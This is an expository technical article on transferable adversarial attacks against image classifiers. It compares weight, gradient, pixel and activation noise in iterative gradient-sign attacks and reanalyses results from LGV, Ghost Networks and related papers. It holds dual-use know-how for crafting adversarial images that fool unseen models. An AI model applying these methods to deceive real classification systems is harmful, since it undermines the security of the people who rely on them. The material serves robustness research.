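# Random Perturbations of Weights and of Features in Transferable Adversarial Attacks

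## How adversarial examples transfer, and where an attacker can add randomness

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that an image altered to fool one neural network often fools another, even one with a different number of layers or different training data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can build the image on another network and use it against that classifier.

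On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples on one small network and fed them to a slightly smaller one, which misclassified 20.3 per cent of them. The second network made no errors on digits that random noise had distorted more, so a general sensitivity to distortion does not explain the transfer.

Attackers have since found many ways to make transfer more likely, and a good number of them add randomness while making the image. Where the randomness is added seems to matter. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) reported that random noise in a network's weights improves transfer, while random noise in "feature space" does not.

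### Surrogate, target, budget and transfer rate

The surrogate is the network the attacker holds and uses for all computation. The target, which many papers call the "victim", is the unseen network the image is meant to fool. Confusingly, the term "targeted" also describes attacks in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The attacks here are untargeted unless stated otherwise, so any wrong label counts as a success.

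The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far the attacker may change the image. Two common measures of this distance are the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Gubri and colleagues limit it to 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no value in an ordinary 8-bit image may change by more than 4 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and they limit it to 3. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and changing every one by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1. An L2 budget of 3 therefore rules out that change, but the attacker could still change a few pixels by much more than 4/255.

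Perturbation budgets differ between papers. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses 8/255, while *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, uses 16/255. A larger budget makes an attack easier, so success rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

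The rate in question is the transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that fool the target. For N examples with true labels $y_i$ and a target $f$,

$$\text{transfer rate} = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{\text{adv}}) \neq y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Careful experimenters start only from images that the targets classify correctly, since otherwise the target's everyday mistakes would inflate the figure. The rate belongs to a pair of networks taken in one direction. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked pairs of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Examples made on one of them, DenseNet-121, fooled another, VGG-13, 58.7 per cent of the time. In the other direction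 the rate was 15.9 per cent. Similarity between two networks is symmetric, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, it cannot be the whole explanation of transfer.

### One step of the basic attack

Nearly every attack in this literature builds on the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced as the "basic iterative" method. The attacker starts from the original image $x_0 = x$ and repeats

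$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_k; y, w)\right)\right\}.$$

Here $w$ denotes the surrogate's weights and $y$ the true label. The loss $L$ is large when the surrogate gives the true label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per colour value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, and α is the step size. Clip moves any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range to the nearest limit.

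Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 100 and 200 on the 0–255 scale, and the attack has a budget of 4 and a step of 1. The surrogate computes a score $s = 0.02x_1 - 0.01x_2 + 0.5$ and gives the true label the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so it classifies the image correctly whenever $s$ is positive. At the start, $s$ is 0.5, the probability is 0.62 and the loss (minus the logarithm of the probability) is 0.474. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.0076, +0.0038), so the first pixel goes down by one and the second goes up by one, to (99, 201). The score drops to 0.47 and the loss rises to 0.486. Both pixels move equally far, although one gradient entry is twice the size of the other, because the step uses only the signs of the entries. Four steps bring the image to (96, 204), the edge of the budget, and Clip undoes any fifth step.

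The score is still 0.38 at that point. The attack has failed because two pixels are too few. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they have so many inputs. If a linear score has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, then moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while the change to each pixel stays invisible. If the signs of these changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which is nearly 400 times smaller for 150,528 inputs. Adding random noise to the finished image is therefore an ineffective attack. When randomness helps, it does so by changing the direction in which the attacker moves the pixels.

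The toy example also shows what transfer requires. If the target's weights are 0.015 and −0.012, the step to (99, 201) lowers its score too, by 0.027. If they are −0.015 and −0.012, the same step raises its score slightly. The signs of the surrogate's weights must match the target's on enough of the pixels that matter, but the attacker cannot see the target's weights.

### Overfitting, and why fresh randomness might help

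I-FGSM is very effective against its own surrogate but transfers poorly to other models. In the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6 per cent of the time. They fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5 per cent of the time and ViT, a vision transformer, 7.5 per cent. The one-step version of the attack, which uses the whole perturbation budget in a single step, was weaker on the surrogate but transferred better. It fooled ResNet-50 49.2 per cent of the time, VGG-16 54.6 per cent and ViT 11.9 per cent.

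*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) attributes this to the greedy updates of I-FGSM, which follows the sign of the local gradient at every step, easily ends in a poor local maximum of the loss, and so "overfits" the surrogate. In training, a network overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold for new data. In an attack, the attacker adjusts pixels instead of weights, the surrogate corresponds to the training data, and the target corresponds to the new data. Attacking one surrogate is therefore a bit like training on a single example.

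The evidence is mixed on whether iterative attacks transfer better than single-step ones. Wu and colleagues found that the iterative attack transferred better for most surrogate-target pairs, and worse mainly when the surrogate was a VGG network and the target came from another family. They used five fairly large steps, while other groups use ten or more small ones, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both kinds of attack succeed more often on the surrogate than on other models.

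The usual cure for overfitting in training is to vary the data. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, carried this over to attacks: at each step, with probability one half, they resized the image at random and padded it before computing the gradient. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and its successor Inception-v4 as the target, the transfer rate went from 14.8 to 35.5 per cent, and success on the surrogate stayed at 99.9 per cent. The attacker is in effect maximising a different quantity. Write $e$ for whatever is random, and the aim becomes the average loss

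$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[L(x'; y, w, e)\right]$$

over all the images $x'$ within the budget. A weakness that exists only for one exact setting of the surrogate contributes little to this average, while a weakness that survives the randomness contributes a lot.

If the attacker draws a new $e$ at every step, each gradient (before the sign function) is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average, and the effects of individual draws tend to average out over the run. Li and colleagues describe the average as an attack on an ensemble of infinitely many networks. Keeping a single draw throughout would instead give one slightly perturbed surrogate, just as easy to overfit as the original.

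The attacker hopes that weaknesses that persist under the randomness are shared by other networks, but there is no guarantee that the target shares them. That depends on whether the random changes resemble the real differences between networks. Too much noise also makes the surrogate classify badly, so its gradients become a poor guide to any target.

### Four places for the noise

An attacker running I-FGSM can add randomness at four points in the computation. In the table, $e_k$ is noise drawn afresh at step $k$, typically from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and a strength σ that the attacker chooses. In the last row, $a$ is the part of the surrogate up to some inner layer, $b$ is the rest, and $\ell$ is the loss computed from the output of $b$.

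| Name | What the attacker randomises | Gradient used at step $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | the surrogate's weights | $\nabla_x L(x_k; y, w + e_k)$ |
| Gradient noise | the input gradient, after computing it | $\nabla_x L(x_k; y, w) + e_k$ |
| Pixel noise | the image, before computing the gradient | $\nabla_x L(x_k + e_k; y, w)$ |
| Activation noise | the output of an inner layer | $\nabla_x\, \ell\left(b(a(x_k) + e_k), y\right)$ |

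In every row, the attacker adds noise to compute a gradient, then discards the noise. Even pixel noise is absent from the final adversarial image, and the attacker does not modify the target model.

The number of random values an attacker draws at each step depends on where the noise is added. Weight noise on a ResNet-50 takes 25,557,032 values, one for each weight, while gradient or pixel noise on a 224-by-224 image takes 150,528. For activation noise, the number depends on the layer. Some attackers also take several draws per step and average the gradients, as Wu and colleagues do with noisy copies of the image. Li and colleagues combine weight noise and pixel noise in one formula, averaging over draws of both.

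Gradient noise is the only kind that never passes through the network, so the surrogate has no influence on it. The attacker adds it after the surrogate has computed the gradient, just before applying the sign function. In the two-pixel example, a draw of −0.006 on the second gradient entry turns +0.0038 into −0.0022, so the second pixel goes down to 199 instead of up to 201. The other kinds of noise change what the surrogate computes, so its layers shape their effect on the gradient.

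Adding noise to the weights causes a problem in networks that use batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales activations using a mean and variance estimated during training. The noise shifts the activations, so these statistics no longer match them. Gubri and colleagues therefore recomputed the statistics on 10 per cent of the training data after each change of weights.

### Two meanings of "feature"

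In the older machine-learning sense, a feature is one coordinate of the input. When Goodfellow and colleagues write of "the precision of an individual input feature", they mean the 1/255 step of a pixel value. The word can also mean something that an inner layer of a network computes. Szegedy and colleagues describe earlier work that treats the activation of a hidden unit as a meaningful feature, such as a response to one kind of pen stroke in a digit.

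The literature on transfer uses "feature" in both senses. Gubri and colleagues use "feature space" to mean the space of input images, and the noise they added there was gradient noise. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) adds activation noise to "intermediate features" and reports that this improves transfer. The two findings concern different experiments, so they contradict each other only if "feature" is wrongly taken to mean the same thing in both papers. Even the input sense is ambiguous, since pixel noise and gradient noise both have one random number per colour value, but pixel noise is added before the gradient is computed and gradient noise is added after. Whether random perturbations of features help transfer therefore depends on which of these operations is meant.

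Random perturbation can also be confused with attacks that push features in a chosen direction. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues describes many such attacks. The Intermediate Level Attack takes an existing adversarial example and enlarges the difference between its activations and those of the clean image at a given layer. The Feature Importance-aware Attack estimates which activations matter most for the correct answer and suppresses them. It masks the image at random to make that estimate, but the direction in which it pushes the features is not random. Attacks like these replace the loss that the attacker maximises, whereas activation noise keeps the same loss and perturbs the network used to compute the gradient.

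Pixel perturbations can also be directed. At each step, Reverse Adversarial Perturbation, another attack in the review, adds the small pixel change that most weakens the attack, rather than a random one. Directed attacks can transfer very well. Their success is good evidence that inner layers are worth attacking, but weak evidence that random noise helps, because a well-chosen direction can work where a random one does nothing.

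## The 2022 experiment that set weight noise against feature noise

Gubri and colleagues ran this comparison before building LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity), an attack that uses sets of weights collected by training the surrogate a little further. They wanted to know whether small moves in weight space improve transfer, so they ran I-FGSM with Gaussian weight noise and, separately, with Gaussian gradient noise (their noise in "feature space"). Weight noise raised the transfer rate on all eight targets, while gradient noise made almost no difference.

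### Surrogates, targets and steps

Every surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each of the three runs used a new one, drawn from a set of networks trained with the same settings but from different random starting weights. The targets were eight pretrained convolutional networks from the PyTorch library: another ResNet-50, three of its relatives (ResNet-152, ResNeXt-50 and WideResNet-50) and four networks of other designs (DenseNet-201, VGG19, Inception v1 and Inception v3). Each run had its own random set of 2,000 test images that all eight targets classify correctly.

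The attack took 50 steps, each a tenth of the budget long. The attack on the unmodified surrogate peaked at roughly 50 steps, so running too long did not weaken the baseline. Under the L-infinity budget, each step follows the signs of the gradient, so a pixel can reach its limit in ten steps and has forty more in which to move back. Under the L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to the step length.

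Each step used a single gradient, with or without noise, so every variant used the same amount of computation during the attack. The noisy surrogates needed extra computation beforehand, because recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics for 50 weight changes takes the equivalent of five full passes over the training set.

The group tuned the strength of each kind of noise on separate images from the training data. They used one value for all eight targets, since a real attacker would not know which target to tune for.

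### Fresh noise on the weights

The group named the weight-noise attack RD, for random directions. At each of the 50 steps, they added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to each of the surrogate's 25.6 million weights. With so many weights, the length of the noise vector is always close to $0.005 \times \sqrt{25{,}557{,}032}$, or about 25, so every step attacks a network at nearly the same distance from the original but in a new direction.

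The table gives the average transfer rates over the three runs, in per cent.

| Target | L-infinity, no noise | L-infinity, RD | L2, no noise | L2, RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 60.6 | 53.9 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 40.5 | 37.9 | 55.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8 | 39.9 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5 | 44.4 | 40.5 | 59.7 |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 34.5 |
| VGG19 | 16.6 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 31.5 |
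| Inception v1 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 19.6 |
| Inception v3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

All sixteen rates go up. The gain on Inception v3 under L-infinity is the least certain, because at 1.3 points it is about the size of the spread between runs (a standard deviation of 1.0 without noise and 0.7 with it). The L2 gain for the same target is clearer.

Under L-infinity, RD raises the success rate by 11 to 15 percentage points within the ResNet family and by 1 to 6 points outside it. Most of this difference arises because the plain attack already transfers better within the family. Relative to the no-noise rate, the gains across all eight targets are 25 to 41 per cent under L-infinity and 38 to 52 per cent under L2. RD seems to multiply whatever transfer the plain attack already has. Distant targets remain hard to attack, and under L-infinity about 93 in 100 images still fail against Inception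 v3.

Gubri and colleagues report that weight noise improves transfer only within a narrow range of standard deviations. How far the noise moves the weights helps explain why. They found that moving 100 units from the original weights in a random direction raised the surrogate's loss on ordinary images to about 6.7, close to the 6.9 that random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give. The best noise moves the weights a quarter of that distance. A standard deviation of 0.02 would move every noisy copy the full 100 units, where the network does little better than guessing and its gradients are useless to an attacker.

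At a noise level of 0.005, the surrogate's accuracy is 76.17 per cent, about the same as the 76.14 per cent without noise. The 76.17 figure seems to be for the pooled predictions of the 50 noisy copies, since the matching entry for LGV is for an ensemble of 40 models. A single copy may well be somewhat less accurate.

In a separate experiment, the group shifted the surrogate along ten random directions, one at a time, and ran all 50 steps of the attack on each shifted network. None of the ten directions improved transfer, and the results got steadily worse with distance, so the random moves apparently do not land on a better surrogate. The gain in RD must therefore come from changing the direction between steps, which makes it harder for the attack to overfit any one network.

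Later attacks still draw new randomness at every step, but they use a different kind. *RaPA* (2025), for instance, switches off a random subset of the surrogate's weights at each step of attacks that aim for one particular wrong label.

### Noise on the gradient

The group tried adding gradient noise with standard deviations from 0.0000001 to 0.01 and found no improvement at any of them. Gradient noise is also new at every step, so this result suggests that variety is not all that matters.

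The 2022 paper shows this only as curves. The doctoral thesis of its first author, Gubri (2023), *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, gives the numbers for the L-infinity budget, using the noise strength that did best on the validation images. The transfer rate was 46.4 per cent on ResNet-50, against 45.3 without noise, and 5.6 on Inception v3, against 5.3. The rate rose on four targets, fell on three and stayed at 17.5 on DenseNet-201. No rate changed by more than 1.2 points, which is well within the spread between runs. These figures show that no strength helped, but they do not show that gradient noise is harmless, because they are for the best strength, and very weak noise gives practically the same result as the plain attack.

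A null result like this is informative only if the experiment included large enough noise. If all the noise had been far smaller than the gradient, it would have changed hardly any signs, and the attack would have been nearly identical to I-FGSM. Noise whose standard deviation equals the size of a gradient entry flips that entry's sign about one time in six, so the tested range needs to include noise at least that large.

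In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured an average input-gradient norm of 0.10 on an ordinary Inception v3, which allows a rough estimate of the noise's relative size. If this is the L2 norm and a ResNet-50 is similar, a typical entry in a gradient of 150,528 colour values is about 0.00026. The noise would then have ranged from about 2,600 times smaller than a typical entry to nearly 40 times larger. The estimate is less reliable for the later steps of an attack, because the gradient tends to grow as the surrogate loses confidence in the true label.

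Gubri and colleagues plotted the results for the ResNet-50 target on a vertical scale that goes down to 20 per cent, less than half the success rate of the noiseless attack. The scales for the other seven targets also start well below the rate without noise. The strongest noise presumably overwhelmed the gradient. If so, the strengths tested ranged from negligible to ruinous, and the failure to find a useful one in between is fairly convincing.

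The noise that failed was isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction, and was added to the gradient after the surrogate had computed it. Gubri and colleagues attribute the contrast with RD to the shape of the noise. Weight noise also ends up as noise on the gradient, they argue, but it has passed through the network and is stronger in some directions than in others.

In the thesis, Gubri changed "feature space" to "input space" and qualified the claim that random directions there do not increase transfer with the words "when not ensembled". He added the qualification because Wu and colleagues had improved transfer in 2018 by averaging gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Gubri says he left out the averaging on purpose, to see what the noise does by itself.

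That is a fair reason for the design, but it omits a second difference, which is that Wu and colleagues added noise to pixels, while this arm added it to gradients. Averaging gradients over noisy images gives the gradient of a smoothed loss, which can point in a different direction from the plain gradient. Averaging over many draws of gradient noise cancels the noise and leaves the plain gradient, so ensembling could not have helped this arm. The thesis's new name, "input space", still covers both kinds of noise.

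### A random first step on the image

Gubri and colleagues present their null result as an extension of an earlier one. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues were studying adversarial training, which hardens a network by training it on adversarial examples. They suspected that the loss is unusually jagged right next to an image, so that a gradient taken there misleads the attacker. They therefore used half of the budget to move every colour value up or down at random, and the other half to take a single gradient step from the new position towards the label that the network considered least likely.

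Against the surrogate itself this worked well. On Inception v3 the error rate rose from 69.6 to 80.0 per cent, and on a version hardened by adversarial training it rose from 26.6 to 64.8. Transfer went the other way. Tramèr and colleagues tested 20 pairs of different networks on 10,000 images, and the rate fell for all of them. Between ordinary networks the drop was small: examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 37.2 per cent of the time instead of 39.2, and no such pair lost more than 3.6 points. When the surrogate was a hardened network and the target an ordinary one, the loss was between 6 and 10 points. (These rates include images that the targets get wrong without any attack, roughly a fifth of the total for the ordinary Inception v3.)

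This is hard to treat as the same phenomenon as gradient noise, because the random step stays in the image. Half of the perturbation budget goes to random signs, which have very little effect on any network, and only half is left for the directed step. Transfer could fall for that reason alone, even if the gradient at the new position were a better guide to other networks than the gradient at the old one. The comparison is between a full directed step and a half-random one, so it cannot separate the effect of the smaller directed step from the effect of the changed gradient. It does show that an attacker with one step should not use half of it for noise, but it provides little evidence about noise that the attacker discards after computing the gradient.

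### Random changes inside the network

The tables in the 2022 paper contain a better test of the general claim about features than either of these experiments. Gubri and colleagues compared LGV with several existing attacks, including Ghost Networks, which makes random changes inside the surrogate. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, describe these changes as "feature-level perturbations", which are activation noise in the terms used above.

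In a ResNet the changes are very simple. The network is a chain of blocks, and each block computes a correction $F(x_l)$ and adds it to its own input $x_l$, which arrives unchanged along a "skip connection". Ghost Networks multiplies that input by a random number:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l x_l + F(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda].$$

For ResNet-50, Λ is 0.22, so each skip connection carries between 78 and 122 per cent of its usual signal. The factors multiply along the chain, so deeper networks need a narrower range (0.12 for ResNet-152). Li, Bai and colleagues chose these values so that the surrogate's accuracy dropped by about 10 per cent. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so one draw takes 16 random numbers, whereas RD takes more than 25 million.

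As with weight noise in RD, their own results show that a single altered network is a worse surrogate than the original, but a succession of them is a better one. The attacks used ten steps of I-FGSM on a ResNet-50, and the transfer rate was averaged over eight other networks, three of them adversarially trained. The plain attack had a transfer rate of 16.3 per cent. Keeping one random draw for the whole attack lowered the rate to 8.4 per cent, while making a fresh draw at each step raised it to 23.4 per cent with almost the same amount of computation.

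The next table compares RD with Ghost Networks under the L-infinity budget. The last column is for random resizing and padding of the image, which Xie and colleagues introduced.

| Target | RD | Ghost Networks | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 40.5 | 43.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 39.9 | 43.3 | 59.6 |
| WideResNet-50 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 61.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 22.9 | 24.8 | 41.6 |
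| VGG19 | 22.7 | 24.1 | 39.7 |
| Inception v1 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 27.7 |
| Inception v3 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 15.2 |

Ghost Networks beats RD on every target by 0.2 to 3.4 points, and again on every target under L2, by 0.9 to 4.5 points. Many of these differences are no larger than the spread between runs, and the sixteen comparisons are not independent, so they support little more than the claim that Ghost Networks is as good as RD and perhaps slightly better. Even this rules out a broad reading of the paper's conclusion in which "feature space" means the inner layers, because random perturbation there helps as much as random perturbation of the weights.

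The broad reading also fails for the image. Random resizing beats RD on every target and more than doubles RD's rate on Inception v3, so randomness on the input side can greatly improve transfer when it enters before the surrogate computes the gradient. This does not contradict the narrow finding about gradients, because a resize is not white noise.

Gubri and colleagues had seen the Ghost Networks figures, of course, and they have a reply. They suggest that methods like this one are "cheap and bad proxies" for sampling in weight space: scaling the skip connections at random roughly imitates a move to nearby weights, and LGV makes such moves properly. There is something to the idea. The formula above can be rewritten as $\lambda_l\,(x_l + F(x_l)/\lambda_l)$, so scaling the skip connection amounts to rescaling the block's correction, which an attacker could do by changing weights, followed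 by a rescaling of the whole output. The line between activation noise and weight noise is not sharp here. (In the thesis the same sentence calls these changes "input perturbations", apparently a casualty of the renaming, since nothing happens to the input.)

The evidence comes from combining the two methods. Adding Ghost Networks to LGV lowers the transfer rate on ResNet-50 from 95.4 to 94.2 per cent, and it lowers the rate on all eight targets under both budgets, by between 0.5 and 2.9 points. If Ghost Networks supplied variety that weight sampling lacks, we would expect it to raise the rate somewhere. Adding random resizing to LGV also slightly lowers the rate on ResNet-50, but it raises the rate on Inception v3 from 25.3 to 38.9 per cent.

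The argument is suggestive, but the drop with Ghost Networks may have a simpler cause. The range of 0.22 suits an ordinary ResNet-50, which can tolerate some loss of accuracy. LGV's models have together already lost about five points, and the same disturbance may push them too far. Adding RD to those models would have helped test this. If weight noise also lowered their success rate, the drop with Ghost Networks would not specifically support the idea that feature noise is a proxy for weight noise. The group added weight noise only to the average of LGV's weights, where it helped, and did not try Ghost Networks on that average. The two methods start from the same network only with the ordinary surrogate, where feature noise, the supposed proxy, does at least as well as weight noise.

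The comparison would have been cleaner with another arm that added independent Gaussian noise to the output of an inner layer, tuned in the same way as RD. Ghost Networks is only a partial substitute, because it rescales everything a skip connection carries by a single random number. Without that arm, the experiment compares noise that goes through the surrogate with noise that never enters it, and the difference in results could be due as much to this as to perturbing the weights.

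The choice of surrogate may also matter. Results for Ghost Networks vary a good deal between surrogates. Inception v3 has no skip connections, so Li, Bai and colleagues instead switched off a random 0.6 per cent of the activations throughout the network. Making a new random selection at each step raised the average transfer rate from 5.3 to 6.3 per cent, compared with a gain of seven points from ResNet-50. RD's results might vary as much, but the 2022 experiment could not have detected this because all of Gubri and colleagues' surrogates were ResNet-50s.

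## What each kind of noise does to the attack's gradient

Gubri and colleagues' argument about the shape of the noise takes a few lines of calculus, and nearly the same calculus applies to pixel noise and activation noise. The argument correctly describes how the kinds of noise differ, but it doesn't explain why the difference should help an attack.

### Weight noise to first order

Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L(x; y, w)$ and $J$ for the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the gradient at colour value $i$ changes as weight $j$ increases. For a ResNet-50, $J$ has 150,528 rows and 25,557,032 columns, nearly four trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. If the attacker adds a small noise vector $e$ to the weights, a Taylor expansion gives

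$$\nabla_x L(x; y, w + e) = g + Je + \text{smaller terms}.$$

When $e$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2 I$, the term $Je$ is also Gaussian with mean zero, and its covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Je\,e^{\top}J^{\top}\right] = \sigma^2 JJ^{\top}.$$

Gubri and colleagues derive this in their appendix and call the result "structured feature noise". Gradient noise has covariance $\sigma^2 I$, so its variance is the same at every colour value and there is no correlation between colour values. With weight noise, the variance at colour value $i$ is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squares in row $i$ of $J$. The noise is therefore larger at colour values where the gradient is more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

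The derivation assumes that the loss is twice continuously differentiable. The loss of a ResNet-50 is not, because the network's ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have a kink at zero. Gubri and colleagues justify dropping the smaller terms on the grounds that the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.005. But the error depends on the length of the whole noise vector, which is about 25, so the approximation may be inaccurate even though each weight changes little.

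A result for a related attack gives some reason for caution about $g + Je$. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, modelled random resizing of the image as a fixed linear operation on the gradient. They measured a residual of 1.04 to 1.28 and concluded that the model does not describe the real gradient. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding check for $g + Je$.

### Pixel noise and activation noise

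For pixel noise, the matrix in the expansion is the Hessian in the pixels, $H$, which holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of colour values:

$$\nabla_x L(x + e; y, w) \approx g + He.$$

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) uses this expansion for a shift along the gradient, but it also holds for a random shift. The covariance is $\sigma^2 H^2$, since $H$ is symmetric. *Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017), a study of how networks train, derives the same form without approximation for a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise in the data.

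For activation noise, let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the noisy layer's output with respect to the pixels, and $K$ the Hessian of the loss with respect to that output. The noise $e$ changes the gradient at the layer's output by about $Ke$, and backpropagation to the pixels turns this change into $A^{\top}Ke$. The paper by Gubri and colleagues contains only two rows of the table below, the weight-noise row and the gradient-noise row it is contrasted with. The activation-noise row follows from the same expansion and the chain rule.

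| Noise | First-order change in the gradient | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | $Je$ | $\sigma^2 JJ^{\top}$ |
| Pixel noise | $He$ | $\sigma^2 H^2$ |
| Activation noise | $A^{\top}Ke$ | $\sigma^2 A^{\top}K^2A$ |
| Gradient noise | $e$ | $\sigma^2 I$ |

In general, the first three kinds of noise are all structured. Pixel noise is an extreme case in a ReLU network. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's 1,000 class scores are linear functions of the pixels, so moving the pixels changes only the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. These 1,000 derivatives always sum to zero, so the noise on the gradient spans at most 999 of the 150,528 dimensions. Weight noise has no such limit because it also changes the linear functions. In practice, pixel noise strong enough to be useful will switch many units, so the limit no longer holds.

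### A two-layer linear network

A network small enough to work out by hand shows that noise can pass through a network and still come out isotropic. Take two pixels, a hidden layer $Wx$ and an output

$$f = v^{\top}Wx, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

We fix the slope of the loss with respect to $f$ at 1, so that only the network affects the noise. The input gradient is then $W^{\top}v = (3,\, 0.1)$.

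If the attacker adds independent noise $e$ with standard deviation 1 to the two entries of $v$, the gradient becomes $W^{\top}(v + e)$. The noise on the gradient is then $(3e_1,\, 0.1e_2)$, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.1. The layer below the noisy weights amplifies the noise in one direction and reduces it in the other.

Now suppose the attacker adds the noise to the four entries of $W$ instead, as a random matrix $E$. The gradient becomes $W^{\top}v + E^{\top}v$. The two entries of $E^{\top}v$ are uncorrelated, and each is the sum of two independent draws, so each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. This noise is isotropic because no layer lies between $W$ and the pixels to give it structure. Noise gets its structure from the layers it passes through on its way back to the image, so perturbing weights does not guarantee structured noise.

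Adding noise $e$ to the hidden layer gives $f = v^{\top}(Wx + e)$. The extra term $v^{\top}e$ does not depend on $x$, so the gradient is still $(3,\, 0.1)$. In general, additive activation noise does not change the gradient of a linear network with a fixed loss slope. Wang and colleagues found that it helps in real networks, so there it must act through the nonlinearities, including the curvature of the loss.

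Noise with mean zero can change the average gradient when a ReLU follows the noisy hidden layer. With both pixels equal to 1, the hidden values are 3 and 0.1. Noise of standard deviation 1 almost never pushes the first below zero, but it pushes the second below zero 46 per cent of the time, which makes the second gradient entry zero. The average gradient therefore changes from $(3,\, 0.1)$ to about $(2.996,\, 0.054)$, with the second entry nearly halved.

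Unlike adding noise to the hidden values, multiplying them by random factors, as dropout and Ghost Networks do, changes the gradient even in the linear network, because scaling a hidden unit has the same effect as scaling the weight applied to it. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, prove this equivalence for dropout, which they rewrite as correlated weight noise. Gubri and colleagues suggest that such methods are poor proxies for weight noise. The equivalence supports the idea that they are proxies but does not show that they are poor ones.

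### Weight noise as noise on a layer's output

Kingma and colleagues also give an exact link between weight noise and additive noise. Suppose a fully connected layer receives the vector $a$, and every weight has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Each output is a sum of the inputs times their weights, so the variance of the noise on it is

$$\sum_i a_i^2\sigma^2 = \sigma^2\lVert a\rVert^2.$$

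The noise in each output has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert a\rVert$, so it grows with the length of the layer's input $a$. For $a = (3, 4)$ it is $5\sigma$. Different outputs use different weights, so their noise is independent. Perturbing the weights is therefore the same as adding isotropic Gaussian noise to the layer's output. Kingma and colleagues sample this output noise directly to save computation in training, a technique they call local reparameterisation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces a million random numbers per example with a thousand.

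The equivalence fails in convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) point out in *Flipout* that it is exact only for fully connected networks without weight sharing. If two positions receive the inputs $a$ and $a'$, the noise on their outputs has covariance $\sigma^2\, a \cdot a'$. For the inputs $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, the correlation is 24/25, or 0.96. Similar patches of the image therefore receive almost identical noise, whereas independent activation noise would be uncorrelated between them. A ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, which holds about 8 per cent of its weights, so for most of the network weight noise is equivalent to correlated activation noise at best.

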